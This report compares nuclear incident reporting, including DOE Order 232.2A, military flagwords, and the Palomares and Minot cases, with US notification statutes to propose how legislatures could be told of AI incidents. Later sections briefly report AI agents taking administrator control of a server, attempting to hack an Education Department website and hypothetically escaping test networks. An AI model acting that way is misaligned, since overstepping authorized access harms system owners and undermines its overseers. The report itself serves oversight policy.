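Ordinary near misses are rated only Informational, but separate criteria put some of the most dangerous ones at a higher level. A contractor must file a High report if no documented controls remain to prevent an accidental nuclear chain reaction, even if some undocumented barrier has prevented one. It must also file a High report if unauthorized electrical energy enters a nuclear explosive. An AI program could likewise rank a near miss by the harm it could have caused.

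The order's "management concerns" group covers events that nobody foresaw. The contractor must report an event that meets no other criterion if the Facility Manager or line management considers it significant for safety or a concern for other facilities. But these reports are always Informational, the lowest level, so even a very serious event could start there if nobody had thought to list it. The first notice is not due until the close of the next business day, and the program office in charge can let the site keep the report in a local system.

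Another criterion partly solves this problem. A formal shutdown that senior managers order for safety reasons, whatever its cause, is High if it requires corrective action before work resumes. The British institute's decision to end all its test runs in July 2026 would probably have qualified. But this criterion gives a manager who wants to avoid a High report a reason not to order a formal shutdown. For an AI program, it would be simpler to let staff place an unlisted event at any level and have someone outside the test team review their choice.

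The same group includes events that could worry local officials or the press, damage the department's credibility or lead to inquiries at headquarters. A legislature might want this criterion too, because it would cover events, such as a model filing visa applications on a government website, that do little harm but that members would be annoyed to learn about from a newspaper.

Small events can also matter if they keep happening. According to *Categorizing Recurring Events and Conditions*, a worksheet from EFCOG, a group of department contractors, an earlier version of the order required periodic trend analysis to find recurring occurrences. Order 232.2A does not require sites to do this. Managers can report a "series of events" as a management concern, and a headquarters office periodically analyzes the data when program offices ask.

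The order lets contractors combine reports of one kind of minor event. When routine surveys find radioactive contamination left over from old operations, the contractor may file a single report each quarter, as long as it identifies every instance. An AI program could do the same when agents repeatedly try to reach the same blocked address. The report would give the number of attempts, and a sudden rise would require a separate report.

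### Secret events and the missing link to Congress

The reporting database is unclassified, and the department automatically posts final reports for public release, so contractors may not enter classified information. When an occurrence involves classified information, the contractor must still submit an unclassified version of the report by the usual deadline.

Some events never reach the database. Contractors are not allowed to enter or even mention incidents of counterintelligence concern, such as those involving foreign governments, and most security events are reported through other channels. If a foreign agent stole an AI model from a weapons laboratory, the occurrence database might have no record of the theft, and a committee that relied on it would not know the record was missing.

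The order's main limit for a legislature is that it does not require anyone to tell Congress about an event. Reports go to the Facility Representative and the database, and events with broader implications are also reported to the headquarters emergency operations center. The order leaves other reporting duties intact, but none of its severity levels requires notice to a committee. Congressional staff can read the public reports, but the final report on a High event may not appear for two months, and the public version may omit the secret details that a cleared committee would most want. A legislature that adopted these levels for AI would need to add a rule requiring an incident notice to its oversight committee for every High event.

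### What the number of reports shows

Sites, including secret ones, use the system regularly. They filed 947 reports in fiscal 2022, 1,104 in 2023, 1,059 in 2024 and 917 in 2025, according to the Department of Energy. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the department's weapons laboratories, accounted for 1,814 reports, or 45 percent of the four-year total.

The 17 percent fall from 2023 to 2025 is harder to interpret. Work may have become safer, or staff may have reported a smaller share of incidents. Program offices can also keep Informational reports out of the database, so the total may change when an office changes its policy.

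The totals also don't show how many reports were late, missing or filed at too low a level. To find out, an auditor would have to compare the reports with other records, such as medical files and maintenance logs. Under the order, the department's Office of Enterprise Assessments monitors compliance. Facility Representatives must also check how contractors judge the significance of events, but the order requires them to approve only the final High reports. A contractor that moved an event from High to Low would avoid that approval and would not have to include causes and corrective actions in the report.

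### The rewrites of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 the department's Office of Nuclear Energy, which oversees civilian reactor work, replaced Order 232.2A with its own shorter version at the facilities it is responsible for. That version, the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025), has a single level with a high threshold, much like the second flat rule in the AI example.

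| | Order 232.2A | Office of Nuclear Energy order |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 70 in ten groups | 27 in seven groups |
| Levels | Three | None |
| First notice after categorization | 2 hours for High and Low | 4 hours |
| Final report | 60 days for High | 90 days in a table, 60 days in the text |
| Near misses and management concerns | Informational | No criterion |
| Risk of a nuclear chain reaction | Accidents and several kinds of lost or weakened control | Accidents only |
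| Department's review of the final report | Must approve or reject a High report | "Should" review it |

The shorter order is easier to follow, and it still gives staff two hours to categorize an event. But most of the requirements it drops provided early warning. A facility that lost its controls against a chain reaction would have to report the loss only if the event also met another criterion, such as a breach of a technical safety requirement. The order also has no group for unforeseen events. The conflict over the final deadline looks like a drafting error, but a contractor could reasonably rely on the later date.

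The public did not know about this order for months. NPR (2026) reported in January that the department had rewritten its nuclear rules and shared them with companies in a program to build new reactors quickly. The department said cutting unnecessary regulation would speed up innovation without jeopardizing safety. In response to a Freedom of Information Act request, it told NPR that it had posted the rules on a public website, which it had done by late February.

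A broader overhaul followed in August 2026. Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) describes a first phase in which the department revised or cancelled about 58 directives. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), the department argues that the changes give scientists more time for research while keeping strong protections for workers and the public.

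Order 232.2A seems to have been among the orders the department cancelled. A list of directives in the contract of Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, marks the order as removed on August 18, 2026. No other order on the list has occurrence reporting in its title. It is unclear whether the weapons laboratories' contracts still include 232.2A. A contractor's duties under a cancelled order last until the department changes the contract.

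Some reporting will almost certainly continue. The Department of Energy's *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), an August 5 order on sharing lessons between sites, still directs headquarters staff to analyze occurrence reports and gives daily occurrence summaries as an example of their output. The department also reissued its emergency rules that day as *Comprehensive Emergency Management System* (2026). Reports of lesser events are at greater risk. If each laboratory sorts these events in its own way, nobody will be able to add them up or compare sites.

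Two senior Democrats on the congressional appropriations committees, Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, raised this concern in a November 20 letter to the department's acting inspector general (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). They counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, fewer than Berkeley Lab counted. They warned that the changes "eliminate standardized occurrence and injury reporting" and asked for an investigation into who drafted them and whether anyone assessed the risks. They also asked the inspector general to brief committee staff within 30 days on the scope and timing of a review.

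They wrote three months after the department announced the changes. An agency can rewrite an internal order much faster than Congress can amend a statute, so a legislature that wants severity levels and deadlines for AI incidents to last should put at least the basic ones into law. It could leave the detailed criteria to the agency, since they will need updating as models change, and require a milestone notice before any change takes effect.

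## Sending first word of a grave event: nuclear weapon accidents

The Energy Department's Order 232.2A gives a contractor up to four hours to tell the department about a serious event. A US military unit that has an accident with a nuclear weapon must send the Pentagon's command center a first notice, a short early report, within 15 minutes, even if it doesn't yet know what happened. Much of this procedure would suit AI programs. But the Pentagon's policy on these accidents doesn't assign anyone to tell Congress, so a legislature that copied it would have to add that step.

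### What the code words mean

The military marks reports of grave nuclear events with code words called "flagwords". The recipient knows from the flagword how serious the event is and whom to call. The definitions below come from the Department of the Air Force's *Weapons Safety Investigations and Reports* (2024).

| Code word | Event | What it sets in motion |
|---|---|---|
| Nucflash | An event that could create a risk of war, such as an accidental missile launch | A report to the command center within 5 minutes |
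| Broken Arrow | An accident that could not start a war, such as a weapon burning, leaking plutonium or falling from a plane | A report within 15 minutes, a national conference call and a response force |
| Empty Quiver | The loss, theft or seizure of a weapon | The same report and call, with the FBI leading any law enforcement response |
| Bent Spear | A lesser event, such as damage that needs major repair, or a sign that someone armed a weapon without authority | A report on the same deadlines as a Broken Arrow, at least under the Air Force's 2018 rules |
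| Dull Sword | A safety deficiency below all of these | A report through the safety system, for investigation and repair |

The lower categories cover many events that harm nobody. An event can be a Bent Spear if it might lead to an accident or cause a bad public reaction. A unit must report a Dull Sword if a flood or an earthquake leaves any doubt about a weapon's condition. Using uncertified software on a weapon system that requires nuclear certification is also a Dull Sword, so units would already have to report an AI tool installed there without approval.

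Dull Swords are fairly common. Kristensen's *Nuclear Safety and the Saga About the Missing Bent Spear* describes a list of 237 from 2001 to October 2007, or about three a month. The list came from Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that then ran its nuclear bombers. The true number is probably higher, because until 2005 the Air Force deleted these records once it had fixed the problem, or two years after the first report.

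A safety investigator chooses the code word for the safety report and can change it as facts come in. But the investigator may downgrade it only if the weapons safety office at the Air Force Safety Center agrees. This keeps a base from downgrading a Broken Arrow to a Bent Spear on its own. The unit must also send an operational report to the command center, and neither report replaces the other.

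The code words are more precise than the ordinary terms around them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon Incidents* (2010), an instruction last amended in 2018, counts accidents as "nuclear weapon incidents". The glossary of its parent directive, *DoD Response to U.S. Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2020), limits the term to intentional acts. An officer could lose much of the 15 minutes working out which definition applied.

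### The first 15 minutes

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Accident Response Procedures (NARP)* (2013), a manual last updated in 2020, sets out the route of the first report:

1. The lowest level of command that knows of the accident makes a voice report within 15 minutes of its occurrence. The report goes to the National Joint Operations and Intelligence Center, which is part of the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon.
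2. The unit sends a written message within an hour of the accident, with more about conditions at the site and the response.
3. The center convenes a conference call. Participants may include the White House Situation Room, the State, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the FBI and the military command for the region.
4. During the call, an officer of the Joint Staff puts a regional commander in charge and orders forces to the site.
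5. The center also notifies the Secretary of Defense and the Secretary's deputy.

The base reports directly to the top and tells its own superiors at the same time. The manual forbids the base to hold the report while the news moves up the chain of command. In many organizations, each manager wants to understand bad news before passing it on. If six managers each took 20 minutes, the news would take two hours to reach the top.

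The military treats every nuclear weapon incident as a possible hostile act until an investigation shows otherwise. The first calls are the same whether or not the event was an accident, so nobody has to decide that before making them.

Under the Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting* (2026), an instruction issued on July 1, Air Force units now post the report in a classified chat room that the center monitors, then immediately telephone the Joint Staff. Commanders may not delay a report to get more information or to check whether another unit is already reporting the same event. If two units report the same event, a service watch cell, a headquarters team that monitors reports, chooses which one continues reporting.

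The deadlines have become slightly looser. The Department of the Air Force's *Operational Reporting (OPREP)* (2018), which the 2026 instruction replaced, called them "requirements", while the new text calls them "timing goals". The deadline for reports that concern only Air Force leaders also went from 15 minutes to 30. The deadline for nuclear accidents is still 15 minutes, and the Pentagon's manual still makes it mandatory.

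All these deadlines run from the accident itself, so they can't be met if nobody notices it in time. In 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads and didn't notice for about 36 hours, long after a 15-minute deadline would have passed.

### What the first report contains

*U.S. Definitions of Nuclear Incidents*, an unofficial compilation with examples from 1992 and 1993, lists 12 items for a Broken Arrow report:

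- **The event:** time and place, the number and type of weapons, casualties, damage, and the cause with a description
- **The danger:** radiation readings, a fallout forecast, and the condition of the weapons with any safety measures
- **The response:** actions under way, news releases, public and political implications, and recommended corrections

The unit reports only what it knows so far. In the compilation's invented example, a truck carrying a Trident missile catches fire at Pearl Harbor. The caller reports two dead and three wounded, says that the missile did not explode or burn and that fire hoses are cooling it, and warns that reporters are on their way. The caller says only that no recommendation for corrective action is available yet. The whole report would take about a minute to read aloud.

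An Empty Quiver report adds the thieves' known or suspected escape route, the makeup of the recovery force, and the radio or telephone links to the pursuing team. These items help the people on the call act immediately, while most of the Broken Arrow items help them judge how serious the event is.

The compilation includes a field for the cause, but the Air Force's later manual, from 2018, barred speculation about causes, responsibility, equipment failure or legal liability. It also barred quotations and opinions from witnesses. These rules protect the report's accuracy and probably make it easier to send, since a commander who does not have to assign blame has less reason to call a lawyer first.

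### Correcting the first report

An early report will often be wrong, so the Air Force has a separate type of report for each kind of later news. The Department of the Air Force lists these in its 2026 instruction:

| Report | When the unit sends it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | At once | Include whatever is available |
| Follow-up | When new details arrive | Include only what is new |
| Corrected copy | When the unit finds an error | State what changed |
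| Upgrade | When new facts meet a higher category | Start again as an initial report at the higher level |
| Final | When the situation is stable, or after seven days without further information | The watch cell may close the report or extend the deadline |

The corrected copy is especially useful for a legislature because it has to show what changed. If an agency just sends a committee an improved version, members may not notice that the number of affected servers has gone from 4 to 41.

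Upgrading a report could mislead a committee about timing. The instruction dates an upgraded report from when the unit received the information that raised the report's level. If a unit first reported an event on Monday and upgraded it on Thursday, the subject line would show Thursday's date. A notice to a committee should keep both dates so that members can see how long the event stayed in the lower category.

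Some of the most important facts about an accident take weeks to establish. On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell from it. Engineers at Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, reported in February that one bomb had gone through most of its arming sequence, according to the National Security Archive (2022), which published the declassified reports. A switch in the "safe" position had prevented a detonation. The first people at the site could have reported that two bombs had fallen and neither had exploded, but not how close one had come to detonating.

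### Where the instructions leave Congress

The Pentagon's 2010 instruction requires the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acting through the command center, to tell the Secretary of Defense and the White House about an accident immediately. The military service concerned must send the Secretary a final report within 30 days of completing its investigation. The instruction does not require either the notice or the final report to go to Congress. The 2020 directive adds a yearly report from the Secretary to the President on readiness for such accidents. It does not require reporting to Congress either, and the manual's list of people whom the command center must notify includes no member or committee of Congress.

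The Department of Defense's *Notification Procedures for Accidents and Significant Incidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (1976) named 16 offices or groups to notify, none of them in Congress. The list ran from the Secretary of Defense to the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, and the Joint Chiefs could add others.

These documents organize an emergency response, in which a congressional committee has no part. Separate statutes create the duty to inform Congress, and the department has officials whose job is to deal with Congress, so the omission does not mean that the Pentagon withholds news of accidents from members. But the watch officer's notification list includes no committee, which leaves members dependent on someone else remembering to tell them later.

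The written rules for informing the public are firmer than those for informing congressional committees. The Pentagon normally refuses to confirm or deny that a nuclear weapon is at any particular place. But the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Guidance for Nuclear Weapon and Radiological Material Incidents* (2023) requires the commander at the site of an accident in the United States to confirm a weapon's presence if the public is or may be in danger.

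### Palomares, Thule and Damascus

On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its refueling tanker over the village of Palomares in southern Spain. Seven of the eleven airmen died, and four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them went off on impact and scattered plutonium over the fields. A third landed largely intact, and the fourth fell into the Mediterranean.

President Lyndon Johnson heard of the accident that morning. News of the crash appeared the next day, and by January 20 it was on the front pages. The US government waited until early March to admit publicly that a bomb was missing. The Navy recovered it on April 7.

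The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the responsible committee in Congress, and the Defense Department had a legal duty to keep it informed. It is uncertain whether members heard about the bombs before the newspapers did, or whether anyone told them about the missing bomb before March. The committee's files in the National Archives are the most likely place to find out.

Two years later, on January 21, 1968, a cabin fire forced the crew of another B-52 to bail out near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One of the seven men died. The plane crashed onto the sea ice, where the conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off and spread plutonium. The Air Force knew of the crash that day, and the Pentagon announced it on January 22, so a private notice to the Joint Committee could have preceded the public news by about a day at most. As with Palomares, the committee may or may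 not have received one.

The third accident happened in the United States, at a Titan II missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas. On the evening of September 18, 1980, an airman working in the silo dropped a heavy socket, which fell and punctured a fuel tank. Air Force headquarters staff were soon advising the crew by telephone, and local reporters gathered on the road outside. At about 3 a.m. on September 19, the missile exploded, killing one airman and injuring 21 other people. The blast threw the nuclear warhead out of the silo, and it landed nearby without detonating or leaking radiation.

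The Air Force would not confirm that the missile had carried a warhead. Vice President Walter Mondale was in Arkansas that day for a Democratic convention. Eric Schlosser recounts in *Command and Control* (2013) that Mondale had to press the Secretary of Defense by telephone to find out. If the Vice President had to insist, members of Congress probably had trouble getting an answer too, although it is uncertain when the Arkansas delegation first received official word. Senator David Pryor of Arkansas had already been pressing the Air Force about the safety of its Titan missiles. The press reported the fuel leak before the explosion, ahead of any official notice that came afterward.

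### The missiles that flew from Minot

On August 29, 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota attached 12 cruise missiles to a B-52 for a flight to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. All the missiles should have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The plane flew the next day. The missiles sat without proper guard for hours at both bases before a crew at Barksdale noticed the nuclear warheads on the evening of the flight.

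Senior officials heard quickly, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates knew by August 31. The public heard on September 5, when *Military Times* published a story by Michael Hoffman. Leaders of the armed services committees responded publicly that day, but it is unclear whether they had heard privately in the six days since the discovery. Kristensen argues that without Hoffman's reporting the incident would probably have stayed in secret files. Nobody can test that claim, but no rule in the Pentagon's accident instructions would have prevented the incident from staying secret.

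The Senate Armed Services Committee held a hearing in February 2008, more than five months after the story. General Daniel Darnell told senators that investigations had produced 132 safety recommendations and that the Air Force had completed nearly a quarter of them. Members could ask about causes and corrective steps only because they knew about the event.

The Minot event also shows how a code word can fail. News reports and an article on the Pentagon's website called the event a Bent Spear, as did Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Of Bent Spears and Broken Arrows* (2008). But when Kristensen asked Air Combat Command for its list of Bent Spears and Dull Swords since 1992, the list included no Bent Spears. An officer said off the record that the Air Force had not formally designated the event because it did not quite know what to call it. The Air Force did not answer three months of calls and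 emails about the omission, so the officer's explanation is the only one available.

| Event | First report inside the executive | First public news | Notice to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palomares | January 17, 1966 | January 18, 1966 | Date uncertain |
| Thule | January 21, 1968 | January 22, 1968 | Date uncertain |
| Damascus | September 18, 1980 | September 18, 1980 | Date uncertain |
| Minot | By August 31, 2007 | September 5, 2007 | By September 5; any earlier notice is uncertain |

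In all four cases, the internal report came first. The first three accidents involved a crash or a visible emergency, so the government could not have kept them from the public for long. At Minot nothing burned or exploded, and the public learned of the incident six days after its discovery. An AI incident on a closed network would be much more like the one at Minot.

Accident reporting could not alert Congress to dangers that had not yet caused an accident, and these could stay out of sight for years. Sandia warned in 1974 that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems, but the response was mostly delay, according to a history by the former Sandia official William Stevens. According to the National Security Archive, senior officials were still avoiding questions in the 1980s about a nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert. Senator John Glenn took an interest around 1989,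 the laboratories' directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. By the end of 1990, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney had banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

### What an AI program could copy

An AI program could assign fixed words to certain kinds of incidents and require staff to escalate whenever one applies. If there had been such a word for agents having administrator control of a server they should not control, OpenAI's on-call staff would have had to call someone outside the team about the alert of June 27.

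Staff need a default rule for events that none of the words fit. The Air Force's 2018 manual let commanders report significant events that were not on its list, and the 2026 instruction tells units to use the highest category when several apply. An AI program could combine the two by requiring staff to use the word for the higher category whenever they are unsure.

The rules that allow a first report to be incomplete and ban speculation would also work well for AI incidents. The first notice should describe what the system did and leave its motives for later. For example, it should say "At 2:05 p.m. the model opened a connection to a server outside the test network" rather than "the model tried to escape," which is a theory. An engineer can report the connection without knowing whether the cause was a software bug, a badly worded prompt or a model pursuing its own aim. A committee can wait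 87 days for a fuller explanation, as long as the British institute's took, but it needs to know about the event much sooner.

The duty to correct matters more if the first report can be rough. A committee that receives the first notice should also receive every correction, labeled as a correction. Regular updates would work better for AI than the Air Force's seven-day limit, which would be too short because an investigation may find nothing new for a week and then turn up something serious.

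The military also practices sending these reports. In an exercise called White Pinnacle, a regional command sends a unit a simulated task without warning, and the unit has 20 minutes to respond through the real reporting channel. An AI laboratory could run the same drill a few times a year and include a committee's staff director among the recipients. The drill would show whether the telephone numbers work and whether the night staff know the code words.

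The Air Force uses a report called Crescent Edge for special access programs, which are too secret for ordinary channels and whose existence may itself be secret. The caller gives a name, an office, a telephone number and the program manager's contact details, but may not mention the program's name or what happened. A code word indicates only how senior the recipient must be. An agency could alert a cleared committee in the same way within hours and give the details later in a secure room, so secrecy would be a weak excuse for a late first notice.

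### Where the comparison fails

People can count nuclear weapons. At Palomares, the Air Force knew that the plane had carried four bombs, so after finding three it knew the search would be complete when it found the fourth. Even the failure at Minot was a counting failure, which a simple check of the missiles would have prevented.

A thief can copy an AI model's file and leave the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. Recovering one copy would not close the case, because there might be others. An AI version of Empty Quiver would have to cover *possible* copying, and the report would need to include who had access, how much data left the network and over what period.

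Misconduct by a model can also be more ambiguous than a burning missile. Staff may see an agent reading files and disagree about whether it had permission. If the top code word requires proof that the agent broke a rule, they will spend the first hours arguing. It would be better to define the code words by what staff can see quickly, such as contact with an outside system or a change to the real test records.

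An AI event may still be going on when the first report goes out. The report therefore needs fields that the Broken Arrow format lacks: when the behavior was first and last seen, whether it has stopped, and how anyone knows. It should also label any early count as a minimum, because the true number may be far higher, as it was in the attack on Hugging Face.

The same model may be running in many places at once. A fault in it affects every office that uses it, and agents can copy each other's misbehavior. The people who most needed to know about the Damascus accident were within a few miles of the silo, but those who most need to know about an AI incident could be at dozens of agencies and companies. The first notice should therefore list where else the program knows the model is in use. If the list includes a program under a different committee, that committee needs the notice too.

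## Carrying the report from the executive to the legislature

The United States has no general law requiring an agency to tell Congress when a program goes wrong. Congress has passed separate laws for particular hazards, often after a scandal or an accident. An agency therefore has to report an AI incident to Congress only if the incident also falls under one of these laws, for example as a nuclear accident, an intelligence failure or a major cyber incident. An AI agent that broke out of a government test network without hurting anyone or leaking a secret might not fall under any of them.

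### Existing duties to report unplanned events

| Duty | Trigger | Who decides | Deadline | Recipients | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal occurrences (section 208, Energy Reorganization Act of 1974) | An "unscheduled incident or event" significant for public health or safety | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Annual report; basic facts to the public within 15 days | Congress and the public | Date, place, nature, consequences, causes and corrective action |
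| Intelligence failures (50 U.S.C. 3092) | "Any significant intelligence failure" | Intelligence chiefs | No fixed date | Intelligence committees | Written facts and an explanation of their significance |
| Security failures in nuclear weapons programs (10 U.S.C. 6225, formerly 50 U.S.C. 2656) | A failure or compromise "likely to cause significant harm" | Secretary of Energy | 30 days after the department determines that it happened | Armed Services Committees | A notification, with no required contents |
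| Security failures in defense programs (10 U.S.C. 2723) | Much the same, for defense operations, systems and technology | Secretary of Defense | 30 days after the department determines that it happened | Armed Services Committees | A notification |
| Major cyber incidents (44 U.S.C. 3554) | A "major incident" | The affected agency, under White House guidance | 7 days after there is a "reasonable basis" to conclude that it happened | Five named committees, plus those that authorize and fund the agency | First notice, later supplements and an annual report |
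| Nuclear chain reaction accidents (10 U.S.C. 6266) | An accident that injures or kills someone or shuts down a facility | Secretary of Energy or head of the nuclear weapons agency | 15 days after the accident | "Appropriate congressional committees" | A description, including the cause |
| Air releases at Hanford (10 U.S.C. 6204) | An "improper release" above legal limits | Secretary of Energy | Notice in 2 business days, briefing in 7 | Defense committees | Cause if known, cleanup plans, costs and timelines |

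Suppose an event happens on Monday, June 1, 2026, and officials discover it and judge it reportable that day. Congress would hear of a Hanford release by June 3, a major cyber incident by June 8, a chain reaction accident by June 16 and a security failure by July 1. An abnormal occurrence would go into a report on the fiscal year ending in September, and Congress might not receive that report until 2027. Reports to the intelligence committees would have no fixed deadline.

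Officials can rarely judge an event so quickly. If the Pentagon took until September 1 to determine that a security failure had happened, its notice would not be due until October 1. The law does not limit how long that determination can take, whereas the Energy Department's occurrence order gave its contractors two hours to categorize an event.

### Accident laws that cover any cause

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's duty to report abnormal occurrences to Congress would apply whether a burst pipe or an AI system shut off a reactor's cooling, because the definition does not depend on the cause. But the commission regulates commercial reactors and the medical and industrial use of radioactive material, not AI laboratories or nuclear weapons laboratories. Many of its recent reports describe patients who received the wrong dose of radiation. Congress changed the reports from quarterly to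 annual in the 1990s to reduce paperwork.

The two narrower nuclear duties work the same way. Under the U.S. Code's *Notification of nuclear criticality and non-nuclear incidents*, the deadline runs from the accident itself, which is reasonable because a chain reaction that injures someone is hard to overlook. The U.S. Code's *Notification regarding air release of radioactive or hazardous material* covers waste at Hanford, a former plutonium factory in Washington State. If an AI agent running the ventilation there released radioactive dust, Congress would hear within two business days after the Energy Secretary was told. If the agent took over the ventilation controls but released nothing, this law would not require notice.

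Another law covers the theft, loss or release of dangerous biological agents involving the Defense Department. Congress rewrote the law's notice provision in December 2023, according to the U.S. Code. The earlier version gave the department 15 days to notify Congress, counted from its notice to another authority. Counting from an earlier notice is useful for AI incidents too, because it is easier to establish when an agency sent a letter than when it first understood what had happened.

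The Hanford rule is the best of these models for reporting AI incidents. It requires a quick notice, which can go out before anyone knows the cause, and then a briefing five business days later. An AI version would need a different trigger, such as a breach of a system's authorized limits, because misconduct by an AI system is often harder to measure than a release of radioactive material.

### Spies at the weapons laboratories

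The duties to report security failures date from a scandal over Chinese espionage. In May 1999, a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox reported that weak security at the Energy Department had let China acquire classified nuclear weapons information. According to the Arms Control Association's *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, the committee found the department's security and counterintelligence completely inadequate.

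The scandal was partly about what Congress had known. Notra Trulock, the Energy Department's former intelligence director, testified that a superior, Elizabeth Moler, had blocked a briefing to the House Intelligence Committee in 1998. Moler disputed this. In September 1999 Congress passed a defense law requiring the Energy and Defense Departments to notify the Armed Services Committees of serious security failures. The same law set up the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency within the Energy Department. According to Cumming's *Intelligence Reform at the Department of Energy* (2006), reported security and counterintelligence lapses prompted the agency's creation.

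The criminal case that followed is a reason to keep accusations out of a first notice. Prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets but never with espionage. After nine months in jail, Lee pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized for the detention.

The Energy Department's duty to notify Congress of security failures moved to a new section number in December 2025. The U.S. Code's *Notice to congressional committees of certain security and counterintelligence failures* requires notice of any "national security or counterintelligence failure or compromise of classified information" at a department facility that the Secretary considers likely to cause significant harm. The department may not withhold information from the Armed Services Committees on the grounds that sharing it would be an unauthorized disclosure. This removes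 the most obvious excuse for not reporting, but it has no effect if the Secretary decides that the harm is not significant.

The Secretary would have to notify Congress if an AI agent at Los Alamos copied secret weapon designs to an unclassified server and the likely harm was significant, even if no spy was involved. If the agent took control of the server but copied nothing, lawyers would have to decide whether this was a "national security failure", which the section does not define. They could reasonably decide that it was not. The section fits espionage much better than a malfunction, because it calls a reportable event an "intelligence loss" and requires the Secretary to consult the Director of National Intelligence and the FBI, as appropriate, before notifying anyone.

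The Pentagon's version is more likely to cover such an event, since it refers to a "security" failure relating to any defense system or technology. An agent escaping from a military test network might well qualify, but the escape would have to be reported to Congress only if the Secretary of Defense considered significant harm likely.

### Failures in intelligence work

The U.S. Code's *Reporting of intelligence activities other than covert actions* requires intelligence chiefs to report significant failures in writing, with a concise statement of the facts and an explanation of why the failures matter. It leaves the detailed standards to the Director of National Intelligence.

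The law does not define a significant intelligence failure, and the phrase is broad enough to include accidents. In April 2001 the Peruvian air force shot down a plane carrying American missionaries after a surveillance crew working for the CIA had identified it as a possible drug flight. A woman and her baby daughter died. This was plainly a failure in an intelligence program, though it involved no spy or leak. Congress knew about the accident, which was public, but the CIA's inspector general later found that the agency had not told Congress about earlier warning signs, which were violations of the program's rules in previous shootdowns.

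If an intelligence agency used an AI agent to collect foreign communications and the agent broke into an American hospital's network instead, the agency would almost certainly have to tell the committees. The President must also report illegal intelligence activities to them promptly. The duty is less certain if the agency was only testing the agent. An official could argue that a test is not an intelligence activity, or that a failed test is not a significant failure. If a model did far better than expected, that result would be even harder to describe as a failure.

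### Major cyber incidents

The duty to report cyber incidents comes closest to covering an AI system's own misconduct. Federal law defines an incident as an event that endangers information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates the law or an agency's security or acceptable-use rules. The definition does not require an outside intruder, so it would cover an AI agent that took administrator control of an agency's server without permission.

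Agencies must send Congress an individual notice only for a "major" incident, which the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 117-274* describes as a subset of all cyber incidents. The U.S. Code leaves the definition of "major" to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB's guidance has generally required that an incident be likely to cause demonstrable harm, for example to national security, foreign relations, the economy or public confidence. It has also treated unauthorized access to the personal data of 100,000 or more people as major.

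Agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, and OMB counted only 11 of them as major, or about one in 2,900. If AI agents had taken over a civilian agency's internal server, as OpenAI's agents did to the company's server in June 2026, the agency would probably have included the event in its annual report only as part of a total.

Under the U.S. Code, the seven days start when there is a "reasonable basis" to conclude that a major incident happened. This is better than waiting for a formal decision, because an auditor can later judge when the evidence was good enough. In the fall of 2015, a departing employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation copied sensitive data. The agency's inspector general concluded that the agency had reasonable grounds to call this a major incident by December 2 and should have told Congress by December 9. The agency told Congress 79 days late, on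 February 26, 2016.

A separate rule in the U.S. Code covers breaches of personal data. It gives an agency 30 days after discovering unauthorized access or acquisition to notify Congress, and adds the House and Senate Judiciary Committees to the recipients. This rule could cover an AI agent that opened tax records without permission, even if it didn't send them anywhere. Intelligence agencies are an exception and notify only the appropriate committees.

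### OpenAI's agents on government websites

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and with Census Bureau data. The information was public. ABC News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reports that the company found no use of SEC credentials, no access to accounts or nonpublic information, no changes to SEC data or systems, and no sign of a compromise. The company said that notifying an organization did not mean a security incident had occurred.

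Outside researchers found a more troubling case on an Education Department website. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research lab Transluce, reports that agents made more than 200,000 requests to the site on June 17, apparently to look up school statistics. The requests included a rudimentary hacking attempt, which failed. The requests matched a question in a public test of web research, so the agents had probably not been asked to hack anything. The researchers told the department on September 25, 100 days after the event. The department found no effect on its website or databases.

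| Question under the cyber law | SEC and Census data | Education Department website |
|---|---|---|
| Did agents obtain nonpublic information? | No | No |
| Was it an incident? | Perhaps, if the agents broke a site's usage rules | Probably, because they attempted a break-in |
| Was it a major incident? | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Did the agency have to notify Congress individually? | No | No |

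That result is defensible for each event alone. If every agency had to tell Congress about every clumsy attack on a public website, the committees would receive thousands of notices. But Cable and colleagues also found aggressive activity aimed at websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, and agencies in five states, though they could not attribute all of it to OpenAI. When harm is assessed one agency at a time, a pattern across many agencies can go unnoticed. Some office should be able to combine small reports of AI incidents and notify Congress about the pattern.

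The deadline would also have given little protection. Even if the failed attack had counted as major, the Education Department might have had no reasonable basis to conclude that it was until the researchers told it in September. Its notice would then have been due on October 2, more than three months after the attack.

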